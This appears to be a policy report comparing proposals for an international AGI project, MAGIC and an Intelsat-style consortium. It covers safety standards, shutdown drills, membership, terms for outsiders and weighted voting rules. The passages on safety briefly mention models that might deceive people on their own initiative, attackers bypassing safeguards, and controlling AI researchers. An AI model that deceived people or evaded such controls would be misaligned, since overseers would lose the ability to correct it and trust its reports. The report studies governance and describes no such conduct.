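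Companies in the middle tier would have to provide what Miotti calls affirmative evidence of safety. He wants them to show in advance that the risk is acceptably low, as nuclear operators do. For example, a company might have to show that its model could not deceive people on its own initiative, or that bypassing its safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000. By contrast, the companies' own safety policies, known as responsible scaling policies, let a developer continue if its tests find no dangerous abilities. Miotti admits that experts do not yet know how to produce affirmative evidence, so the requirement, taken literally, would close the middle tier as well until they learned how.

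Another addition is an **emergency system** for stopping AI development or withdrawing a model already in use. Officials would monitor developers for signs of danger, raise an alarm if the risk passed a set level, and contact the developer or the owner of the computers to shut the work down. They would practise every few months. In one suggested drill, officials pretend that users have found a way to commit serious cyberattacks with ChatGPT, and OpenAI takes it offline for a few minutes. This would show how long a shutdown takes and who can't be reached. The emergency system is the easiest part of the plan to adopt, because one government could run it without a treaty or a new laboratory.

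Miotti puts national action first for that reason. One major country would limit training runs and build an emergency system, then draft a treaty for others to join. He hoped most of the major AI powers would sign by November 2024, a year after the summit, but they did not.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a draft of that treaty, but it differs slightly from the plan. States would ban AGI for both civilian and military purposes, but would promise only to negotiate in good faith about creating an international agency. The agency would study how to control powerful AI, and could lift the limit on training once it had "compelling evidence" that it could build and deploy AGI safely. The draft does not exempt the agency's own training runs before then, whereas *Taking control* lets MAGIC exceed the limit from the start. The stricter version is easier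 to defend, because if governments impose a ban on the grounds that nobody knows how to build AGI safely, that includes scientists at an international laboratory.

In both versions, the people who would build AGI help decide whether they can do so safely. In the treaty, the agency that wants to build AGI assesses the evidence for its safety. In *Taking control*, MAGIC's researchers decide together with world leaders, by a method that Miotti does not describe. A separate body of inspectors could reduce this conflict of interest. The original MAGIC proposal allows for an outside auditor alongside the laboratory, but none of these documents gives an auditor the power to refuse approval.

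Miotti later co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, which proposes a longer delay. Governments would first prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, and then set up international institutions strong enough to survive rivalry between states. The last phase would focus mainly on the science of building safe and controllable AI.

### The satellite model

MacAskill's plan comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might manage the arrival of very advanced AI. He and his colleague Rose Hadshar described its precedent, Intelsat, in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites. Members invested in the system, paid to use it, and received a return on their investment and access to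 the technical information. COMSAT, an American company that Congress had created for the purpose, managed the system, and other companies competed for the contracts to build it. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and had covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

The United States could have built the satellite system alone. It brought in partners mainly to win over other countries, above all developing ones, during the Cold War, and a system imposed from Washington would have served that purpose badly. The likely alternative was a private network owned by AT&T, which was working on satellites in medium orbits. These needed expensive ground stations and would have served mostly rich countries. The American government used Intelsat to get satellites that stay above a fixed point on the Earth and work with much simpler stations. MacAskill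 and Hadshar conclude that a joint project can influence which version of a technology people build, as well as who owns it.

Intelsat fits AGI better than CERN does in one important respect. Its members expected to sell what they built, so they had to agree from the start on investment, profits and the use of patents. Forethought describes the approach as treating AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon or a science project.

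The comparison with Intelsat is weaker in other respects. AGI would have much greater military value than communications satellites, as Forethought acknowledges, and armed forces in the 1960s could keep separate satellite systems for secret communications. Governments also knew the technology well by then, because they had paid for much of the early research and the American government controlled all the country's rockets. In AI, private companies own nearly all the advanced chips and employ most of the people who know how to use them, so an Intelsat for AGI would depend on its contractors far more than the original did.

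### How Intelsat for AGI would work

MacAskill set out the design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). His unusually demanding definition of AGI covers AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks that people can do, not only cognitive ones, more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

A small group of countries led by the United States would found the organisation and invest in it, with the United States holding just over half the votes. The organisation would then hire one or more companies to develop AGI. MacAskill mentions Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as candidates. These companies would carry out training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than anyone would otherwise pay for. The organisation would own the resulting models and other intellectual property, though its members could vote to transfer the rights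 to a private company.

MacAskill would put half of the computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. The large American share would make the United States more willing to join, and the country has cheaper electricity than most of the other likely founders and more room to expand the supply. Because half the computers would be within reach of one government, he also proposes emergency shut-off switches and a way of splitting the model weights among the founders.

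The draft treaty sets a **lower safety standard** than MAGIC does. A model would count as safe if the project had tested it extensively to minimise the risk of losing control of it, and if it could not help anyone cause a catastrophe, for instance with a new biological weapon. Members would also agree on a responsible scaling policy. Miotti had criticised such policies, partly because companies write and enforce their own. Requiring governments to approve the policy by a supermajority would address that objection. He also objected that such policies let developers continue until a test finds something wrong, which would still be true here unless members wrote a much stricter policy.

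The contractors would concentrate on helpful abilities and hold back dangerous ones. A companion note in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) suggests placing the tightest limits on AI that automates AI research, because it could set off an intelligence explosion, while pushing ahead with abilities such as forecasting and ethical reasoning. The note leaves open whether developers can separate helpful abilities from dangerous ones. This may be hard, since a model that reasons well about forecasts is likely to reason well about experiments too.

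In the original Intelsat, COMSAT managed the contractors for the member governments and had engineers who could judge the contractors' work. MacAskill's plan has no such manager between the board of governors, who come from the larger investing countries, and the company that builds AGI. Forethought says the United States would make the day-to-day decisions, so American officials would presumably supervise the company. They would need a large technical staff to do this well, because otherwise only the company would fully understand what it was building.

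Cost could also be a problem. On current trends, according to Forethought, the largest training run will cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If cost rose in proportion to size, a run three times larger would then cost roughly $3 trillion, and one ten times larger $10 trillion. MacAskill doubts that governments would easily approve even $1 trillion, and would like the project to start fairly soon, while a large lead is still affordable. Governments could also contribute in ways that companies cannot, by ordering power stations, waiving planning and environmental rules, or promising to buy chips years ahead so that manufacturers would risk building more factories.

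Members would replace the first agreement within five years of AGI's arrival, or in 2045 if that came sooner.

MacAskill describes the note as work in progress from a line of research he does not currently plan to pursue, and he expects many of the details to be wrong. He is more confident that someone should work out a good version of the project in advance, in case a sudden event makes governments want one. In the footnotes to Forethought's copy of the note, *An international project to develop AGI*, he adds that he has become more hesitant about the idea since first writing it. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly mild, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Both changes weaken the case for the project, because a lead is less useful if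 progress is gradual, and governments have less reason to take over if companies will make their products safe in order to sell them.

| | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learn to build advanced AI safely while preventing others from building it | Build AGI, and eventually superintelligence, well ahead of any competitor |
| Who does the research | Vetted scientists from member countries | One or more existing companies under contract |
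| Pace | Slow, stopping whenever proof of safety is lacking | Faster than now at first, with pauses at crucial points |
| Safety standard | Provable safety, which the proposal does not define | Extensive testing and a policy that members agree on |
| Site | One isolated facility in a neutral country, or fewer than ten linked laboratories | Data centres in the founding countries, with half the computing power in the United States |
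| Owner | Not stated, though member states would support it jointly | The organisation owns the models, and investors own shares in the organisation |
| Existing companies | Lose their frontier work but keep narrow AI | Can win contracts and buy shares without votes |

### Slowing down or getting ahead

The two plans differ mainly in how they would give developers time to be careful. MAGIC would bar everyone else from building advanced AI, so the laboratory could wait ten years for a proof without losing ground to a rival. The Intelsat plan also requires its members to stop their own frontier work, but MacAskill expects that some countries may not join. His project would therefore build a lead over them and use part of that lead for pauses.

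If the largest training run outside the project grew fourfold every year, a rival would need about nine and a half months to match a run three times larger than its own, and about 20 months to match one ten times larger. Either lead would be long enough for the pauses MacAskill has in mind, since he thinks stopping for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. The real lead could be much shorter, because a rival with better algorithms would need less computing power, and one that stole the weights would catch up immediately.

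MacAskill accepts that his plan would bring AGI sooner. He argues in the footnotes to the Forethought note that a month's pause late in the process would achieve more than a month's pause now, because once AI systems can do research, many more of them could work on safety than there are human researchers today. He thinks these systems would not have to be perfectly aligned, since people could control AI researchers of roughly human ability or pay them.

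Hausenloy and colleagues would not allow that stage to begin until someone had proved that the systems were safe. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether people can rely on AI systems to do research without fully understanding them. MAGIC might spend decades on a problem that such systems could help to solve quickly if they are reliable. If they are not, MacAskill's project would reach the most dangerous stage earlier, with larger models, and would be relying on help from the systems it needed to check.

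A lead is also useful only if the project is willing to give some of it up by pausing. The members of Intelsat for AGI would have invested enormous sums, and every pause would delay their return. The draft treaty has no rule that would trigger a pause. MacAskill leaves that to the responsible scaling policy, which members would write later. Without a firm rule, the project could speed up AGI and never take the pauses that were meant to justify the speedup.

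MAGIC would have no lead to protect it if a large country stayed outside the ban, or joined and cheated. A rival working at the normal pace would soon overtake it, because MAGIC would stop whenever it lacked a proof. The Intelsat plan, by contrast, could tolerate a rival that remained a year behind.

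## Which countries would belong, and what would the rest receive?

A ban on frontier AI work outside the project would bind every country, though few have the chips and researchers to break it. Opening the project to all countries would be fairer, but a small group could set it up faster and guard it more easily. Proposed memberships therefore range from every country to a handful of democracies, and some proposals would exclude both the United States and China.

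### All states

The best case for universal membership is that everyone will live with the consequences of AGI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A more practical argument is that each country that joins a ban leaves one fewer place to train a forbidden model.

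Guterres was speaking at the launch of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China founded with 28 other countries. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia among them, and says the organisation is outside the UN system. WAICO aims to keep AI safe, fair and beneficial, and China has promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. WAICO is not a laboratory, and the United States has not joined.

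Among plans to build AGI, MAGIC comes closest to universal membership. Hausenloy and colleagues would let every state join the ban and share in its benefits, but would keep the research staff small because wider access makes secrets harder to keep. MAGIC would choose researchers for their expertise, screen them for conflicts of interest and security risks, and try to represent as many countries as possible. A state with no researchers in MAGIC would still get economic benefits and a safer world, which Hausenloy and colleagues think is reason enough to join.

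That is plausible for a country without a frontier programme, since it would give up nothing it has now, but much less plausible for China or the United States. A government that closed its own laboratories would want people it trusted inside the only one left, so the vetting would probably turn into a negotiation over national quotas. The MAGIC proposal does not specify who would do the vetting.

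Forethought finds that a UN-led project would be more legitimate than a coalition of democracies but less feasible. It would require more concessions to authoritarian countries, and a deadlock in the Security Council, where five countries have vetoes, could stop it. A separate treaty with its own board, like the IAEA's, could avoid the Council. The harder problem is that the United States would have to give up most of its lead to a body in which it was one of nearly 200 members.

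### The United States and China together

An agreement between the United States and China could cover most of the world's frontier AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of AI computing power at about 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. *International Agreements on AI Safety* concludes that a safety treaty would be effective only if it included both countries. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the two could champion MAGIC with an initial group of supporters, provided they promised early and credibly that all other countries could take part.

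Other countries would have little protection if the United States and China agreed to divide the gains between themselves. At present, though, the two are moving further from any such agreement. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Dario Amodei called for a trade framework for chips and critical components that excluded China, according to ICTbusiness' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group*.

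The best evidence that rival countries could share a project is ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev backed the idea at their 1985 summit, and the seven members signed the founding agreement in 2006. Each makes parts of the reactor and sends them to France, and all have access to the resulting technology. Russia kept delivering parts after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

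ITER has also been very slow. In 2006 its members expected to switch the reactor on in about ten years. The schedule ITER announced in 2024 has research starting in 2034 and full fusion operation in 2039. Splitting the manufacturing among members made the parts harder to fit together, and some needed long repairs. The United States left during the design stage in the late 1990s and came back in 2003.

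Fusion researchers can tolerate such delays because nobody gains a lasting military advantage by finishing first. A reactor of ITER's type is not a weapon, and any commercial power station based on it is decades away, so members lose little by sharing designs with rivals. ITER is good evidence that hostile governments can keep paying for and building one machine through a major war, but poor evidence that they would share the weights of a model that could find weaknesses in each other's defences. An AGI project with ITER's schedule would be useless unless everyone outside it had stopped developing AGI.

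### A coalition of democracies

MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI would have nine founding members. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply machines, materials or components used to make advanced chips. MacAskill chose the Five Eyes because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information, and the other four because they have hard power over AI development.

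He would like the smaller founders to form a coalition first, so that they could bargain with the United States together. The coalition would then reach an agreement and invite others to join. Any government could become a non-founding member by buying equity and accepting the rules. The largest companies could do the same, but without votes.

MacAskill leaves Taiwan off the list to make Chinese participation more likely, although Taiwan has a stronger claim than any other chip supplier because its company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips. The draft treaty includes an invitation for Taiwan to join later as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the Olympic Games. This concession could hurt the project, which would depend on TSMC to expand production and refuse certain customers without giving Taiwan founder's rights in return. China would not have promised anything in exchange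 for leaving Taiwan out at the start.

MacAskill leaves China off the list of founders because he presumes the United States would refuse to include it. The draft treaty invites China by name to become an ordinary member, and rejecting a willing applicant would take a supermajority. China would gain votes, a share of the profits and the right to buy frontier chips. In exchange, it would stop training frontier models without approval and join an organisation in which the United States held most of the votes and only the founders could shut down the computers. China might accept if it expected to lose a race badly, but by then the founders would have less reason to want it as a member.

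The argument for limiting the founders to democracies is partly that a small group of countries that trust each other can agree sooner, as Intelsat's founders did. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) adds that if an intelligence explosion is large enough, the first AGI project could in effect become a world government, so its members' attitudes to power would matter enormously. A group of democracies would probably insist on checks and balances, because each would fear domination by the others.

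Forethought supports this with a survey of 24 countries, in which 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or the armed forces, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project. The difference is large, but 31% is still concerning, and respondents' views about their own country's government are weak evidence of how their diplomats would run an international laboratory.

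One argument against this membership is that the nine founding countries have roughly 760 million people, less than a tenth of humanity. The list includes no country in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, and it leaves out France, which has nuclear weapons and a notable AI company, Mistral. MacAskill acknowledges that the main drawbacks compared with a UN project are less legitimacy and less chance of including China, which could lead to racing or conflict. China has also shown, through WAICO, that it can gather other countries around an alternative. WAICO would need a very different mandate and much more money to build AGI, but a Chinese-led project could recruit its first partners from WAICO's members.

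MacAskill concedes that his list is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". He argues that it may be the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control over AGI, and that the realistic alternative is for one country to make all the decisions. Pressing for a global democracy could make the United States go ahead alone.

*AGI and World Government* also plays down what global membership would add. Going from one ruler to a system that represents a hundred million people multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. Most people with a stake in the outcome are not yet born and would have no vote under either system.

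The comparison with a dictator is persuasive, but the arithmetic is weaker evidence than it seems. It treats each tenfold increase in representation as equally valuable, which implies that disenfranchising nine-tenths of humanity is no worse than replacing ten rulers with one. Someone in Lagos or Dhaka has no reason to accept that. Feasibility is a better defence, though it would justify the list only while a fairer one was infeasible.

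Political leaders have begun to discuss a coalition of democracies that would set standards rather than build AGI. Amodei and Hassabis both called for a US-led coalition at the G7 summit, and Canada supported them (Constantin, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, 2026). The leaders made no binding commitments. Chris Lehane of OpenAI told reporters that agreed standards could help countries keep their access to frontier models (Axios, *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*, 2026). On the same day, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for an organisation open to all countries (Quartz, 2026).

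### Middle powers without either giant

A few days before the summit, Washington ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which gave US allies a strong reason to want frontier AI of their own. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported that French President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to explore access through "trusted partners".

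Abecassis and colleagues, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, had already proposed a joint frontier AI project without the United States or China. Its members would be "bridge powers", countries with significant talent, data and computing power but too little to stay at the frontier alone. Without such a project, they argue, these countries must either depend on foreign models that the owner can restrict or use less AI and fall behind. Members could contribute money, computers, data or staff to a few core facilities. All members might have the right to use the models, or rights in proportion to their contributions. The memo does not name the founding countries.

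The paper argues that the plan is affordable. It projects that the leading training run of 2028 will cost $6.6 billion and the leading computing cluster $20.6 billion, though it warns that the method behind these figures is unreliable. It also notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who left Europe or Canada for California long ago, and the project would have to persuade many of them to return.

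In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates a far higher cost of about $500 billion over four years. More than half would buy and house about three million advanced Nvidia chips. Staff would cost $65 billion, and another $80 billion would go on energy subsidies, payments to regions that host data centres, and other measures to keep voters' support. Leicht claims only that his estimate is the right order of magnitude, but it is the better guide to what members would have to raise because it covers experiments, salaries and failed attempts as well as one cluster and one successful run.

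He would start with the EU, Canada and Australia. He doubts that the United Kingdom, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees and Washington could buy them off one at a time. He describes what a serious attempt would require, but does not expect governments to make one. Brookings is equally doubtful, noting that five American companies would together spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. It advises middle powers to concentrate on robotics and critical infrastructure, where customers care more about who controls a system than about having the best model.

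This version fits this report's definition of a CERN for AGI least well. It would protect its members from dependence but add a third competitor at the frontier, unless the members later used it to negotiate a merger.

### The terms for outsiders

MacAskill's plan divides non-members into countries "in good standing" and the rest. To qualify, a country must verifiably have refrained from training models above the project's compute threshold without permission. It must also not have launched cyberattacks or taken "other aggressive action" against members.

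| | Members | Non-members in good standing | Countries not in good standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Yes, for governments | No | No |
| Profits | In proportion to investment | From equity reserved for them | None |
| Use of the models | Yes | Paid access to models the project chooses to offer | None |
| Right to buy frontier chips | Yes | Not promised | None |
| Trade in AI-related products | Yes | Yes | None |
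| Pledge to respect their sovereignty | Yes | Yes | No |

Countries outside the project would get cheap but restricted access. They could send requests to a model over the internet but would never hold its weights. The sovereignty pledge is a promise not to use AI, or the abilities it provides, to violate any country's sovereignty. The draft treaty also promises outsiders a "fair share" of resources that become valuable because of AGI, but it does not define "fair".

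The project would reserve 10 per cent of its equity for countries in good standing, dividing half equally among them and half according to population. If 185 countries with a combined population of 7.4 billion qualified, and the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year, each country would receive about $270 million, plus nearly $7 per inhabitant. Tuvalu, with around 10,000 people, would receive about $27,000 a head. India would get about $10 billion, or $7 a head, while the United States, as the largest investor, would receive about $1,500 a head. Countries outside the project would have paid nothing for their shares, but for most of them the money would not come close to replacing the wages their people might lose if AGI could do most jobs more cheaply.

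MAGIC's terms are simpler, since every state that signed would share the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues cite as a precedent the rules that let developing countries make patented medicines. As a penalty, members would block exports of AI chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that refused to sign or broke the rules.

### Incentive or coercion?

Such terms are an incentive or coercion depending on what a country would lose by refusing, compared with its position today. Kenya has no frontier programme, so it would give up little by promising not to start one, and it would receive money. China would have to close its leading laboratories or lose all AI-related trade. MacAskill calls this an enforcement mechanism, and for a country in China's position it is coercion, even with the benefits attached.

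The threat would also grow over time. Today a country could survive without AI-related trade, but once AGI helped to design, write or manage nearly everything that companies sell, a ban on such trade would come close to a complete embargo. Even obedient outsiders could lose access to chips that many of them already buy. The draft treaty lists the right to buy chips at least as powerful as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, as a benefit of membership.

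Coercion can be justified. Governments use sanctions against countries that try to build nuclear weapons, and a state that trained a dangerous system would endanger everyone else. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a milder plan that also restricts trade. An international body would certify that countries meet safety standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the others. That plan applies the same standards to everyone, whereas Intelsat for AGI would forbid outsiders to do what its members do together, and the members would decide who was in good standing. An independent tribunal could make those decisions fairer, but the draft does not provide for one.

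The benefits also depend on members keeping their promises. *AGI and World Government* argues that outsiders need credible reassurance, since a country that expects to lose its independence might steal the weights, cut corners on safety in a rival project or attack the data centres. But it describes no way for outsiders to enforce the sovereignty pledge. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 illustrates the risk. Users in allied countries lost access to models they already relied on because of a decision about American security in which their governments had no say. Outsiders would be safer with assets they controlled themselves, such as chips on their own territory and copies of less dangerous models.

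### What the allies can bargain with

The other founders would be negotiating with the United States, which could build AGI without them. MacAskill argues that allies would share the cost, supply talented people and secure the chip supply. He also lists threats they could make. They could withhold chips or chipmaking equipment, sell to China instead, close their markets to American AI, ban their citizens from working on American projects, or start a rival programme, an "Airbus for AGI". Some countries could even threaten cyberattacks or war.

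Lithography machines are the allies' strongest asset. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. German firms supply the mirrors and lasers for these machines, Japan makes many of the chemicals and wafers, and South Korea leads in the memory that AI processors need. Leicht would use these positions as a "coercion shield". If the American government stopped chip sales to the middle powers' project, its members would restrict supplies that American chip companies need. He hopes that Nvidia, which would lose heavily, would then lobby the government to back down.

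Brookings advises against using these assets as leverage, because the United States could respond by adding conditions to chip licences, threatening tariffs or exploiting its allies' dependence on American security. Some American export rules already apply to foreign equipment made with American technology, and ASML builds the light source for its best machines in California. A complete break would therefore stop production on both sides.

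Washington is also discouraging independent groups. In August, Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) reported on plans to press members of Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on AI supply chains. According to Brookings, the State Department drafted a letter telling countries that they could not combine membership with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. The immediate target was WAICO, since Kazakhstan had joined both groups, but the wording could also cover an alliance of middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent.

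MacAskill thinks the threats could work if governments believed AGI was close, because countries that feared losing all their power would do things that seem absurd today. The threats might not need to be very credible, since he asks the United States for relatively little and leaves it in charge of most decisions. But this argument relies on the allies demanding little, and the same threats would probably not win them equal control.

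The other difficulty is that an embargo on lithography machines would affect only chips made later, while the processors already in American data centres would go on working. Refusing to service the machines would hurt sooner, because they need regular maintenance and spare parts, but most of the important machines are in Taiwan, so TSMC's other customers would suffer too. The allies could slow the United States considerably if it needed several more years of growing chip supplies to reach AGI. But an embargo might come too late to matter if the country already had enough chips and AI systems could keep improving the software that runs on them.

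The value of **talent** could disappear even faster. Democracies would find it hard to stop their citizens from working abroad, and many researchers could become American citizens. Leicht expects AI agents to outnumber human workers at frontier companies in 2027. As those agents do more of the research, a company would lose less if a foreign government called its scientists home.

Allies would therefore do best to bargain before the last large orders of chips arrive, and to ask for rights that would last after delivery. Data centres on their own soil, a share of the encrypted weights and a working shut-off switch would be worth more than a promise of consultation, which would mean little once the United States no longer needed its allies. MacAskill's plan offers the founders all three. But they would have to secure these rights while AGI still seemed far enough away for the United States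 to need their help, and at that stage their voters would see the least reason to risk a quarrel with Washington.

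## How would votes be divided, and who could block a decision?

Of the three designs, only MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI gives enough figures to work out who would win a vote. The MAGIC proposal and Hassabis's remarks contain no voting rule. Under MacAskill's design, the United States could decide most matters alone. It is meant to need partners for the most important decisions, but a difference between MacAskill's main text and his draft treaty could let it make those alone too, especially in the project's first years.

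### Quick decisions or protection from the majority

Unanimity lets any member block a decision. This makes joining safe, since the other members can't commit a state to something it opposes, but it also lets a single government delay the rest or demand a concession for its consent. Majority voting with one vote per state is much faster, but nearly half the members may have to accept decisions they voted against. Weighted voting gives members unequal numbers of votes, often according to what they pay in, which is why powerful states like it. Some organisations also divide their members into chambers, groups of states with similar interests, and require each chamber to approve a proposal.

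In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, the legal scholars Posner and Sykes (2014) find all the major voting systems unsatisfactory. They attribute this more to the difficulty of designing a rule that allows efficient decisions and protects each member's legitimate interests than to the great powers. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) quotes their terms for the trade-off. As the required share of votes rises, "decision costs" go up because more states must agree, and "exploitation costs" go down because the majority can outvote fewer states.

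The idea goes back to *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), in which the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock looked for the threshold that minimizes the sum of the two costs. Dougherty et al. explain that this threshold would be unanimity if reaching agreement cost nothing.

Decisions about AGI probably differ too much for a single voting threshold. Nobody can take back model weights once the project has published them, so members could reasonably accept a slow decision on whether to publish. A pause is easier to reverse, which is a reason to let a minority order one. High thresholds also protect members only against new action, because a training run already under way continues if members cannot agree to stop it.

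Posner and Sykes suggest quadratic voting, in which members buy votes and the total cost rises with the square of the number bought. One vote on an issue costs one unit and three votes cost nine, so a state can prevail on the issue it cares about most but cannot afford to do so every time. They accept that the system may be too new or unusual for governments to adopt soon.

Existing international organisations are a mixed guide to how an AGI project should vote. According to data summarised by Forethought, about 45% of international organisations in the decades after the Second World War used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting. Small organisations and those concerned with security were more likely to require unanimity, as NATO does. Development banks usually weight votes by members' financial contributions. An AGI project would resemble both the security organisations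 and the banks, because it would have few members, great military importance and enormous costs.

Many organisations rarely hold a contested vote. Gould (2016), in *What Consensus?*, compiled the rules of 219 international organisations and found a widespread and abrupt rise in consensus decision-making. However, in a survey of about 1,000 delegates to some 50 organisations, also summarised by Forethought, bodies that decided by consensus got lower marks for solving problems. Formal rules matter even where votes are rare, because a government that knows it would lose a vote has a strong reason to settle beforehand.

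### How CERN, ITER and the Seabed Authority decide

CERN's Council aims for consensus and, failing that, normally decides by majority. Germany and Estonia have one vote each, though Germany pays about 120 times as much. According to Forethought, equal voting was controversial, and outside observers pushed for weighted votes. Large members can accept equal votes at CERN because they risk little. A government that loses a vote may have to help pay for an experiment it did not want, but it does not lose control of a technology its security depends on.

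ITER, the fusion project, weights votes by contribution. Europe contributes 45.6%, and each of the other six members 9.1%. But ITER requires unanimity for its budget, the choice of its Director-General, new members, changes to cost sharing and amendments, so India can block these decisions as effectively as Europe can, although it contributes a fifth as much. If a simple majority of the weighted votes were enough, Europe would need only one partner to pass a decision, and the other six would all have to agree to outvote it.

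Forethought's overview suggests that organisations usually apply their strictest rules to money, security and amendments, all of which an AGI project would deal with constantly. The overview is a rough note that relies partly on conversations with language models and omits ITER's detailed rules of procedure, but it is still a useful guide to the general pattern.

The International Seabed Authority, which licenses mining on the deep ocean floor, has the most developed system of voting chambers. Its 36-member Council has three chambers of four states each, for the largest consumers of the minerals, the largest investors in seabed mining and the main land-based exporters. The remaining 24 members form a chamber for developing countries. An important decision needs two thirds of the whole Council and at least a tie in every chamber, so three investor states can block a decision that the other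 33 members support. Decisions on distributing the proceeds must be unanimous.

The political scientist Bräuninger argues that ordinary majority voting can fail when conflicts are visible and lasting, and that separate chambers work better if each represents a key group with its own interests. He found that decisions under the Seabed Authority's system were more likely to be stable. An AGI project would also have groups with lasting differences in interests, such as chip suppliers, investors and countries that only use the models.

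The Seabed Authority is also a closer legal parallel than CERN because it grants exclusive rights. *The Decision-Making Process* (1995), an analysis of the Authority's rules, argues that such a body needs a different procedure from one that only passes recommendations, as the UN General Assembly does. This reasoning applies even more strongly to a project that could decide who may train frontier models.

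But the chambers did not satisfy the United States, which wanted weighted voting and never joined. This is fairly good evidence for MacAskill's view that an AGI project has to offer the Americans more votes than anyone else, though it does not show that they need a majority.

### What Intelsat's members agreed

MacAskill relies on Intelsat as the precedent, but Forethought's account of it contains a small error. Forethought says that the United States started with 60.1% of the votes and that its share could never fall below 50.5%. These figures are inconsistent, because newcomers could take up to 17% of the votes and every original member's share would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore have fallen to 49.9%.

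The annex to the 1964 agreement, in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), and a note in an American law journal, *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965), both give the United States 61.0%. With that figure, the shares of the 19 original participants add up to exactly 100%, and the lowest possible American share is 50.6%. Forethought probably swapped two digits. The difference is less than one point, but it decides whether the United States was certain to keep its majority.

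Shares followed estimates of telephone traffic. The estimates included domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres as well as international ones, which helped the United States because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. Britain had 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, Canada 3.75%, Australia 2.75% and Japan 2.0%.

Intelsat's governing committee had to try to act unanimously. If it failed, a majority of the votes cast could decide ordinary matters, so the United States could win alone. But the committee could not meet unless the members present together held at least 8.5 points more than the largest member, so the United States could not hold a meeting by itself.

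Fourteen kinds of decision needed supporters who together held at least 12.5 points more than the largest member, the United States. These included the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches, charges and the terms for new members. At the start, the threshold was 73.5% of all votes, so the United States had a veto but could not pass a decision alone. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so even with their support it needed at least four more from Europe. Britain, France and West Germany together held 20.6%, which was less than the more than 26.5% needed to block a decision.

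If the committee had not decided within 60 days, the margin on some urgent matters fell to 8.5 points, exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. European governments could therefore delay the first satellites but could not stop them as long as the other four voted together.

As members joined, the original shares shrank but the margins stayed the same. Once newcomers had taken any votes, Canada, Australia and Japan together held fewer than 8.5 points. But the Europeans lost more. If newcomers had taken the full 17%, the newcomers and those three countries would together have held about 24%, enough for the United States to reach its 12.5 points without any European votes. Rules written to protect particular allies can stop protecting them when others buy in, and MacAskill's plan also invites others to buy in.

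The permanent agreements of 1973 were much less favourable to the United States. They capped its share of the vote at 40%, however much it used the system. Important decisions on the board needed either two thirds of the weighted votes or the support of all but three governors. The United States could prevent a two-thirds majority, but to block a decision it also needed at least three other governors on its side. A separate assembly gave each state one vote. According to Forethought, most decisions under the first agreement had been unanimous, so the United States was giving up a power it had seldom used openly.

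### MacAskill's shares and thresholds

MacAskill keeps Intelsat's weighted votes and its higher bar for important matters. Votes follow equity, meaning shares in the organisation:

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Eight other founding members together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10%, reserved for them | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23%, sold in stages | Governments yes, companies and individuals no |

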